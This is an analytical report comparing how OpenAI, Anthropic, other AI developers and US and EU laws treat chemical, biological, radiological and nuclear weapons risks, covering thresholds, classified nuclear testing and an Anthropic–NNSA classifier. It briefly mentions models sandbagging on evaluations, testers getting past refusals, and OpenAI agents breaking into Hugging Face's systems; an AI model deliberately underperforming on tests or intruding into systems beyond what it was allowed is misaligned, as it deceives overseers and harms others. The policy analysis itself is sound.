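A deployment is "covered" if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not already address. Covered deployments include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear ability, so a small OpenAI model specialised in nuclear engineering might not be covered.

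Suppose a new frontier model was unexpectedly good at planning a secret enrichment programme. In 2023, OpenAI would have had to decide whether this raised the model's CBRN grade, and a high grade would have blocked its release. Under the 2025 changes, the finding would go into a periodic review for the Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend changing OpenAI's practices or the framework. OpenAI could still delay the release, but it has not committed to doing so.

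For OpenAI's most capable models, the loss is smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI already treats them as High in biology and chemistry, so it has to protect their weights from theft whatever their nuclear capabilities. But it tailors safeguards against misuse to particular risks, so a filter built to catch questions about viruses may miss questions about reactors.

OpenAI still builds its models to refuse high-risk requests about making weapons, and tests whether they refuse. It promised to consult US national security officials on how to assess nuclear and radiological risks, and to study nuclear risks first. If a model shows a dangerous ability, OpenAI's listed response is to strengthen safeguards and consider further action, in consultation with the US government.

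However, refusal tests cannot replace capability tests, because they measure how often a model declines a set of questions, not how much it could help someone who got around the refusals. For Tracked Categories, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to see what an attacker might get out of it.

The Research Category also describes a different threat. Its nuclear part concerns a model that could make it possible, or much quicker, to develop or obtain a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". That wording does not mention novices, and it would cover a government hiding a weapons programme. It fits the evidence better than the 2023 threshold did, because governments could gain more from AI in this area than novices could.

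### The five criteria

OpenAI also explained for the first time how it decides which risks to track. A Tracked Category has to meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could plausibly reach OpenAI's bar for severe harm.
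4. Net new: the outcome was out of reach with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI says it drew these five criteria partly from Meta's safety framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* calls a capability "risk-relevant" only if it meets all five. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI says its Research Categories could also contribute to severe harm.

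OpenAI explains the nuclear and radiological move in one paragraph and cites no test results. It argues that basic information about nuclear weapons is public, but that the knowledge and expertise needed to make a working one are extensive and classified. Anyone who tried would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Because of these obstacles and the legal controls on information, OpenAI concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

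OpenAI did not publish a score for each weapon against each criterion. In the table below, entries that begin with "OpenAI" come from its documents. The others are inferences from the history and evidence on each weapon.

| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, especially for contagious agents | Yes for small attacks, less so for thousands of deaths | Yes for contamination | OpenAI: significant physical barriers. Close to no path for a novice |
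| Measurable | OpenAI: yes | OpenAI: yes, using biological tests | Mostly | OpenAI: not fully, outside classified settings |
| Severe | OpenAI: potentially more than chemical | Possible, but far beyond any non-state attack so far | Doubtful, on existing damage estimates | OpenAI: probably much more than radiological |
| Net new | Yes, if a model gets novices through the laboratory work | Perhaps for a lone novice, but not for a rich group | Mostly no | Yes for any non-state group |
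| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes for a pandemic | Yes | Partly, since people can clean up much of the contamination | Yes |
| OpenAI's decision | Tracked | Tracked | Research | Research |

Biological weapons meet the criteria most easily, at least when the agent is contagious. Nuclear weapons are clearly severe enough to qualify, so the case for leaving them out depends on the first two criteria. Radiological weapons do worst on severity and on being net new, but OpenAI gave neither as a reason for moving them.

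A strict reading of OpenAI's criteria might have moved chemical weapons out of the tracked categories too. OpenAI tracks them together with biological weapons. If it judged them alone, it would have to explain how a novice could use them to kill thousands of people, which even Aum Shinrikyo did not manage. It would also need separate chemical tests, because it relies on biological results to judge chemical ability. There is still good reason to keep tracking chemical weapons, since terrorists have used them more than any other weapon on the list, but past use is not one of the criteria.

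### Hard to measure does not mean safe

The paragraph on nuclear weapons makes two arguments. The first, that a novice can't get fissile material, is evidence that the risk from novices is low. The second is that OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons development without access to secrets. If that is true, it limits what OpenAI can know about the risk but isn't evidence that the risk is low.

As an invented example, suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model could give dangerous nuclear help. It then runs a test that would catch nine out of ten dangerous models and clear nine out of ten harmless ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6%. If no such test exists, the chance stays at its starting value, which in the nuclear case depends on the physical barriers.

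In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A lack of conclusive tests thus led to stricter safeguards for biology, whereas it helped to justify removing the threshold for nuclear weapons.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence of this difference. A threshold is useful only if someone can tell roughly when a model reaches it. Otherwise, the developer must either never apply the safeguards or always apply them. Always applying them would inconvenience nuclear engineers and students for little benefit if the difficulty of getting fissile material stops novices anyway. Materials are less of an obstacle in biology, so wrongly assuming that a model is harmless is much more dangerous. On this view, the difference in treatment is due more to physical barriers than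 to classification.

But OpenAI's reasoning then depends almost entirely on the physical argument, which it made only briefly. OpenAI also already knew about the difference in materials in 2023, when it grouped all four types of weapon together. The main new element in 2025 was the rule that a tracked risk must be measurable.

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, the ability of models to speed up AI research, even though it is hard to measure precisely. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI describes the acceleration it fears as "hard-to-track". For sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests, OpenAI says it could use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. It could do the same for nuclear knowledge. Testing a model on public questions about physics, engineering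 and nuclear trade would not reveal everything, but it could show whether the model was improving quickly enough to need a closer look from someone with a security clearance.

The phrase "cannot be fully studied" also allows partial study. Biology tests are partial too, as the laboratory trials show, and OpenAI accepts automated tests that only approximate a threshold. For a non-state group, the most important step is getting the material, which depends at least as much on security, deception and smuggling as on weapon design. OpenAI could study some of that work without knowing how a warhead is built, although some information about site security is also secret.

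OpenAI also seems to overstate how far secrecy protects nuclear weapon designs. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were not novices, but they produced a credible design from open sources. This suggests that the difficulty of obtaining fissile material is a much better reason for the change than classification.

A rule that favours measurable risks can also keep existing gaps open. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations". Tests usually mature in fields where a developer has already been running them, and biological tests had been running for much longer than nuclear or radiological ones. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and better tests for its Research Categories, which is the right remedy, but it set no date by which nuclear or radiological testing should be good enough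 to decide again whether to track those risks.

### Reasons that do not fit radiological weapons

OpenAI's argument is almost entirely about nuclear weapons. It is weakest for radiological weapons, which need neither fissile material nor much specialised knowledge. OpenAI says only that its nuclear work also informs its efforts on the "related but distinct" radiological risks.

OpenAI could have made a better case from its own criteria. Sandia's estimates for a dirty bomb in New York fall far below the damage that OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. People had already contaminated part of a city in Goiânia, so a model that helped someone do this would not add a new ability. OpenAI could justify the same decision on these grounds without appealing to secrecy, and it would also know what evidence should change its mind, such as signs that models help novices plan far more damaging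 attacks.

OpenAI's decision to study nuclear risks first is also debatable. It makes sense if the aim is to prevent the worst possible outcome, or to see whether AI could help a government build a bomb in secret. If the concern is still novices, radiological weapons deserve attention sooner, because a novice has a realistic chance of getting the material. They would also be easier for a company to study, since less of the relevant knowledge is secret.

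### What critics thought

Critics of the new version mostly focused on other changes. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the framework and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Neither change concerns nuclear weapons, but both weakened confidence that OpenAI would keep to its earlier limits.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to much of OpenAI's framework but accepted the nuclear and radiological move, writing, "I can live with that." He considers biology by far the biggest of the four threats and thought nuclear and radiological threats were still getting their proper share of attention. He also thought the rewritten biological and chemical thresholds made more sense than the old ones.

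thezvi's main objection still applies to the nuclear decision. He argues that a company should track risks long before they become serious, and that it will fail if it defends only against dangers it can name, measure and describe in detail. OpenAI removed the 2023 version's process for finding "unknown unknowns". An unexpected way to get nuclear material would be a danger of this kind, since most people's confidence about nuclear terrorism depends on a barrier they assume AI cannot weaken.

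However, his argument doesn't show that nuclear weapons need a novice threshold. A developer could watch for surprises through regular testing without promising to block a release if the model reaches a set level of nuclear ability. The 2025 rules don't include this option. Under them, a risk gets either thresholds and tests at each covered deployment or research on no fixed schedule.

### CBRN returns in a legal document

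OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The legal document lists all four types of weapon as one risk category and says that OpenAI estimates how severe and how likely the harm from them would be. The document's three tiers of ability don't reflect this. Tier 2, the novice tier, names only biological or chemical threats and repeats the wording of the High threshold. OpenAI repeats its reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently almost word for word, and again gives no separate reason for radiological ones. It says its safeguards are principally against biological and chemical threats.

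The omission is harder to defend in this document because its threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. By the New York estimates, even the smaller dirty bomb would cause 24 times that much damage, and the evacuation could kill about 800 people. Severity therefore no longer justifies leaving radiological weapons without a tier. OpenAI could still argue that a model would add little to what an attacker can already do, but it does not do so in the document.

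### A rewrite prompted by hacking

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in a document that largely dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that month, points to two computer security developments. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattacks.

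The April 2025 version of the framework still applied in September. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 announcement. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 2026, organises OpenAI's safeguards by stage, from research to public release, rather than by type of weapon.

It is also unclear who will do the nuclear and radiological research. In 2023 OpenAI gave this kind of work to a dedicated Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI says the team remains. Any loss of staff would probably hurt the Research Categories most, because OpenAI has to finish its biological tests before it can release a frontier model but can postpone its nuclear research without delaying the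 release.

Outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether that has happened. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its capability tests for each Tracked Category, usually in a system card. It makes no such promise for Research Categories, so a system card can leave out nuclear and radiological risk without breaking the framework. If it does, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI found no danger or did not test for it.

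Astra's hacking ability may matter more for nuclear security than any physics information it can provide. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A group trying to steal fissile material could use that ability against a nuclear site. Hacking is a Tracked Category, so OpenAI has to test for it and apply safeguards. Those safeguards may do more to keep such groups from getting nuclear material than the old CBRN threshold did.

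## Which weapons do other developers and the law keep in the tier?

OpenAI took nuclear and radiological weapons out of its tier, and Anthropic did much the same ten months later. Meta had already limited its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological threats. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon kept all four types of weapon, and laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice also cover all four. Some companies therefore have a short list in their own safety policy and a longer one in the documents they write to comply with the law.

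### Anthropic's threshold for states

Anthropic's 2024 policy had one weapons threshold, for models that could significantly help novices. In March 2025 Anthropic added a second, for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons. These programmes would already have expert teams. A model could reach the second threshold by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic called the novice threshold CBRN-3 and the state threshold CBRN-4. It expected CBRN-4 to require stronger safeguards but had not yet specified them.

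The state threshold covered governments seeking a first nuclear weapon, which could gain more from AI than a novice could, and it called for different protections. In May 2025 Anthropic explained why its novice-level security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The novice threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a few employees who might steal one added little to it. That reasoning doesn't apply to governments, because a single weapons programme with a stolen model could pose the whole threat.

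### Why Anthropic narrowed its analysis

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the first under a rewritten policy, covered only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explained in a footnote that knowledge can accelerate the development of these weapons much more, whereas radiological and nuclear threats are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". It described the narrower focus as a choice "for the time being" and said it was working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks, but mentioned no equivalent work on radiological ones.

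For novices, the argument holds for both nuclear and radiological weapons. In this respect, Anthropic's one sentence is better than OpenAI's longer explanation, which dealt almost entirely with nuclear weapons.

The argument is weaker for governments. Anthropic's new policy still has a second weapons threshold, but it covers only novel chemical and biological weapons. A model that helped a government hide a uranium enrichment programme would no longer reach either weapons threshold. It might reach another threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, because Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where this would be dangerous. But that threshold requires much more than substantial help, and for now Anthropic tests for it only in AI research.

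According to an appendix to the February report, Anthropic prioritises threats that combine large potential damage with high likelihood, and where AI has a clear role in creating the risk. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless AI is likely to change that pattern. It gives more weight to threats that come with little warning, because there may be no chance to respond once they appear.

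By these criteria, nuclear weapons rank low because private groups are very unlikely to get them, and radiological weapons rank low because past incidents did limited damage. But terrorists' chemical attacks have also done limited damage, so the criteria would support a list of only biological weapons almost as well as the list Anthropic chose.

Anthropic also argues that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin". Its August 2026 risk report unintentionally gave this argument some support. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed that its blocking filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic searched the conversations for harmful biological content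 and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had not covered these platforms.

A company that overlooked such a gap in its highest-priority field would probably not have watched four fields more carefully. But the episode also shows that a shorter list does not guarantee close attention. The missing filters were a failure of basic checks, which expertise on any particular weapon would not have caught.

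Anthropic's usage policy still prohibits all CBRN weapons, and in one passage of the February report Anthropic still describes an attacker seeking help with "a CBRN weapon of concern". The change removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds and the published risk estimates, so a "low" rating in those reports does not cover them.

### What CB-1 and CB-2 mean

Anthropic now labels its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is the novice threshold for known chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. In February Anthropic said that it was highly uncertain, but that the models under its stricter protections "potentially do meet" this threshold. By April it thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, according to *CB Threat Models*.

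Anthropic has reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, once, in version 3.3 of its policy in May 2026. Version 3.4, the latest that Anthropic lists, took effect in July and changed neither weapons threshold.

| CB-2 | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Significantly help a team make and use a novel weapon | Functionally substitute for scarce human expertise |
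| Typical team | Moderately resourced, with expert backing | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new version lowers the required harm and raises the required ability. The team must be able to use the model to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic compares this with a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

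Suppose a well-funded team has a 1% chance of developing such a weapon alone and a 20% chance with a leading specialist (these figures are invented). A model that raised the team's chance to 5% would help significantly, making the risk from that team five times as high. But the model would still fall well short of replacing the specialist, so it would not reach the new threshold.

In August Anthropic said that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold, The Next Web reports. It would have been harder to conclude that they did not meet the February threshold, although the higher bar for harm might still have kept them below it. In September Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not meet the new threshold either.

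thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. An attacker might benefit in other ways, for example if a model let an existing specialist work much faster. He also thinks companies should need much better reasons to relax a threshold when a model is about to reach it, because the point of setting one in advance is to resist that temptation.

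In Anthropic's defence, "significantly help" is a vague test. Any good research tool helps a scientist, so a threshold worded that way could cover models that make little difference to the risk. Under the new wording, the test is whether a model removes the barrier that Anthropic thinks matters most. But a fivefold increase in risk is worth responding to, even if a human specialist would increase it more.

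The threshold's wording affects what Anthropic has to do. Once a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its stricter protections to a wider range of uses. In February it had not yet done so, because blocking more biology and chemistry could also hold back useful medical research. A higher threshold would delay both the wider protection and any harm to that research.

### How the other lists compare

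Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, covered only biological weapons and had a threshold for helping amateurs. In February 2025 it replaced that threshold with one for all four types of weapon. It also began defining attackers by their resources instead of their expertise, at first including only people with few resources and later those with low or medium resources.

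The table compares that framework with Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, and with the three sets of public rules. Developers often revise these documents, so each row gives the year of its wording.

| | Weapons named | Does it refer to novices? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2025) | All four | Indirectly: attackers with low to medium resources |
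| Meta (2025) | Chemical and biological | Yes: people with low or moderate skill |
| Microsoft (2025) | All four | Not in its main definition, which covers any attacker |
| Amazon (2025) | All four | Yes: people who are not experts in the subject |
| xAI (2025) | All four in general terms, with tests on biology and chemistry | No: it limits how often a model may answer dangerous questions |
| EU code of practice (2025) | All four | Indirectly: lower barriers to entry |
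| California's SB 53 (2025) | All four | No: expert-level help to anyone |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended 2026) | All four | No: it closely follows California |

Developers that refer to novices apply the same wording to every weapon they name. Amazon, for example, sets one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if its interactive, expert-level instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, beyond what other public tools allow. Advice cannot replace fissile material, so whether a model reaches the threshold is likely to depend on chemistry and biology.

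Such a broad threshold places little burden on a developer. Including nuclear weapons does not trigger safeguards unnecessarily, as long as the test requires a finished weapon. The risk is that the developer tests only the fields where it expects a problem and lets readers assume it tested all four.

Google DeepMind's reference to resources changes which attackers its threshold covers in some cases. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a great deal of money, so it would fall outside a threshold for low-resource attackers. A wealthy beginner would count as a novice under Amazon's threshold but might have too many resources for Google DeepMind's. For nuclear and radiological weapons, resources are arguably the better measure, since money and contacts are more useful than a science degree for obtaining restricted material.

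xAI's approach has little to do with uplift. Its 2025 framework set a goal that its models should answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions. A developer can easily apply a limit like this to any weapon, including one whose development it can't study in detail. But, like OpenAI's refusal tests, it does not measure how much a model could help someone who got past the refusals.

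### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

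The law thus specifies the quality of the help but not who receives it. It covers both a novice who gets expert-level help with a virus and an engineer who gets it while working on a secret nuclear weapon. Attackers' access to fissile material still matters, because a developer could cite it to argue that the nuclear risk from novices is too small to count.

The law also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion probably covers much radiological advice, and perhaps the kind of open literature that the Livermore physicists used. The law does not specify whether the exclusion still applies when a model gathers scattered public facts, corrects the errors and answers follow-up questions, which is the kind of help that worries Anthropic.

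Second, all the harm must come from a single incident. A group that killed 13 people in each of five chemical attacks would kill 65 in total, but none of the attacks would reach the limit through deaths alone. Serious injuries also count, so an attack like the one in Tokyo might qualify, depending on how badly the survivors were hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's, so a developer can largely use the same weapons-risk analysis for both states.

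The European code of practice, published in July 2025, specifies no comparable death toll. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Developers must consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for attackers, which is close to novice uplift, or significantly increases the harm attackers could do, which can also apply to experts and governments. The code also covers accidents.

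Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories have to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, but they may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. For nuclear weapons, a company could therefore commit to specific conditions for releasing a model without claiming to measure exactly how much the model would help someone build a bomb, an option that OpenAI's own framework lacks.

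### Two documents, two lists

None of these rules requires a separate capability threshold for each type of weapon. A company can name all four types in a legal document, explain that it considers nuclear and radiological risks low, and set detailed thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI does roughly this in its governance framework.

Anthropic separates its main policy from its legal compliance documents more clearly. In December 2025, two months before it narrowed its risk analysis, it published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for California's law, and this framework covers all four types of weapon. Anthropic says in its main policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, such as an existential threat or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and that it deals with legal definitions in the compliance documents. A chemical attack that killed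 60 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would fall far short of the events that Anthropic's main policy prioritises.

There is a reasonable case for having both a broad legal list and a narrower company one. Lawmakers write rules for many companies and can't easily amend them when the evidence changes, so they have good reason to list every weapon that could kill large numbers of people. A company has a limited number of weapons experts and must decide each month what they work on. If it had to study all four types equally, it would probably do less useful work on biology.

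However, the legal document may promise very little about the weapons missing from the company's own list. In California, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes the commitments more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to keep them vague. For example, a promise to "consider" nuclear risk is harder to break or check than a promise to run a particular test before each release.

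In a policy proposal published in June, Anthropic (2026) nevertheless recommended a legal definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which would include all four types of weapon. The proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

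## Who can test a model for nuclear knowledge that is classified?

A developer that lists nuclear weapons in its legal documents still has to assess that risk, and American law makes this much harder than assessing biological risk. Most of the biology that worries developers is in the open literature, so a company can hire virologists to write questions, mark the answers itself and publish the scores. It may choose to keep the questions private to avoid spreading dangerous ideas. A thorough nuclear test, however, would need much information that is Restricted Data, which the US government controls by law.

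### Secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, a rule lawyers call "born secret". As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the rule applies even to a student who works out such information alone. Someone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison.

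Classification complicates every stage of testing a model for nuclear knowledge. A company may be unable to check a model's answer because the correct answer is secret. An official who knows the answer can't simply mark the test, because confirming a correct guess would reveal the secret. Even a list of good questions could reveal which problems a weapons designer has to solve. If a model does badly on a test that the company wrote from public sources, the model may know little, or the company may not have known what to ask.

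The law can also apply to facts that are already public. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had based on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had disclosed together before, and the judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year, after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

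Language models also combine scattered facts, and Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would apply the Act to a model that did so. One preliminary order that binds no other court is weak support for that prediction. Even so, the legal uncertainty gives a company good reason not to run detailed tests by itself, since a successful test might produce Restricted Data on its computers.

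The problem is worse for a company that publishes its model's weights. It cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can still filter the model's answers. Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights from which the public could extract nuclear secrets might themselves be born secret.

Some tests of models' nuclear knowledge can still be done in the open. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Choices varied by model and topic, and how often a model recommended nuclear threats or use in a crisis depended on which state it was advising. International relations experts could write the questions without classified information because the questions concern policy, not how to build weapons.

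Secrecy is also much less of an obstacle to radiological testing. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data does not cover the caesium in a medical device, although operators keep their security arrangements confidential. The Act therefore does little to explain why developers have published so few radiological tests.

### How far a company can get alone

In December 2024, OpenAI reported in the system card for its o1 model that it had run nuclear and radiological tests without using classified information or Restricted Data. It concluded that o1, with its safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. But it warned that it could not assess some steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy.

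The conclusion applies to the model with its safeguards, so it is weaker evidence of what someone could learn by bypassing them. Still, OpenAI did study part of the problem and state the limits of its findings. Four months later it removed its nuclear threshold, partly because it could not fully measure the risk.

### Taking the model to the secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, employs people who know the classified information. In a pilot that began in April 2024, its experts red-teamed Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic could supply the model without learning the secrets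 the NNSA used to judge it.

Anthropic has described this work but not what the experts found. Outsiders therefore don't know whether either model concerned the NNSA, or how the models' answers compared with what a person could learn from a library.

After a year of red-teaming, the two organisations began building a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as energy, medicine and policy. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025 in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

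Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how Anthropic and the NNSA built their classifier. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, written so that it could legally share the list with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into a classifier. To test the classifier without the NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic handing over customers' conversations, Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the intended labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

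### How good is the classifier?

In preliminary tests, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the worrying prompts and none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those figures also reveal roughly what the test set contained. Every error was a worrying prompt that the classifier missed, so

share of worrying prompts × 5.2% ≈ 3.8%

which makes the share about 73%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. With exactly 300, about 80 would have been harmless. Flagging none of 80 is a good result, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have roughly a one-in-eleven chance of achieving it.

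Even a low rate of false alarms matters in real use, because very few people who discuss nuclear topics want a bomb. If 10 out of 100,000 such conversations were worrying and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would catch nine or ten worrying conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. These figures are invented, but they show why a classifier can do well in a test made up mostly of worrying prompts and still need a second check.

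The test may also have been easier for the classifier than real use. Anthropic wrote the prompts with guidance from the same agency that supplied the warning signs, and it improved the classifier between rounds. If it reused prompts from earlier rounds, the final score would somewhat overstate how well the classifier works.

Anthropic saw more false alarms after it deployed the classifier. News from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, had enough context to identify them as harmless. This is encouraging for using the two tools together, though Anthropic did not publish the number of false alarms.

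The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running, entered as part of their routine work. This shows that it worked outside the original test set, but the red-teamers were not trying to get past it. Nobody can calculate how much real misuse the classifier misses, because missed conversations do not appear in the records. At the time, it covered only part of Claude's traffic.

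Like OpenAI's refusal tests, these figures do not measure how much the model could help someone. The NNSA's red-teaming addressed that, but its results remain private.

### A safeguard that needs no threshold

Anthropic deployed the classifier without first having to show that Claude could help a novice build a bomb. Six months later, it removed nuclear weapons from its published risk analysis but continued its nuclear work. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was hiring analysts to prevent nuclear, chemical and biological misuse.

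A nuclear classifier can be worth running even if the risk is very low. It has little effect on most users, as long as it rarely flags students and engineers and someone checks the flags before acting on them. The protections that a threshold triggers are more burdensome.

However, without a threshold, Anthropic has made no public commitment to keep the classifier running or to delay a release if the classifier stops working. The arrangement also depends on the government's goodwill. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic.

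The department does not appear to have announced the outcome. Relations may have improved since then. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* describes the end of a later dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but this does not show whether the nuclear work continued. Anthropic could keep running its existing classifier, but without the NNSA it would struggle to find out whether the warning signs were out of date, or whether a much more capable model had knowledge that Claude 3 Sonnet lacked.

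### Other government testers

The US government had planned to test more than one company's models. In October 2024 the Biden administration's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* instructed the Energy Department to develop rapid, systematic tests of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. It called for the department to be able to run both classified and unclassified tests, including some with Restricted Data. The memorandum does not show how much of this testing system the department later built.

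The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, now has the widest access. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also let experts from across the government test models in classified environments, through a group called TRAINS.

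*US to evaluate upcoming models* lists the Energy Department among the agencies in TRAINS, so the group can probably call on nuclear expertise. But the group had not disclosed which tests it would use. CAISI published a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks, in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity.

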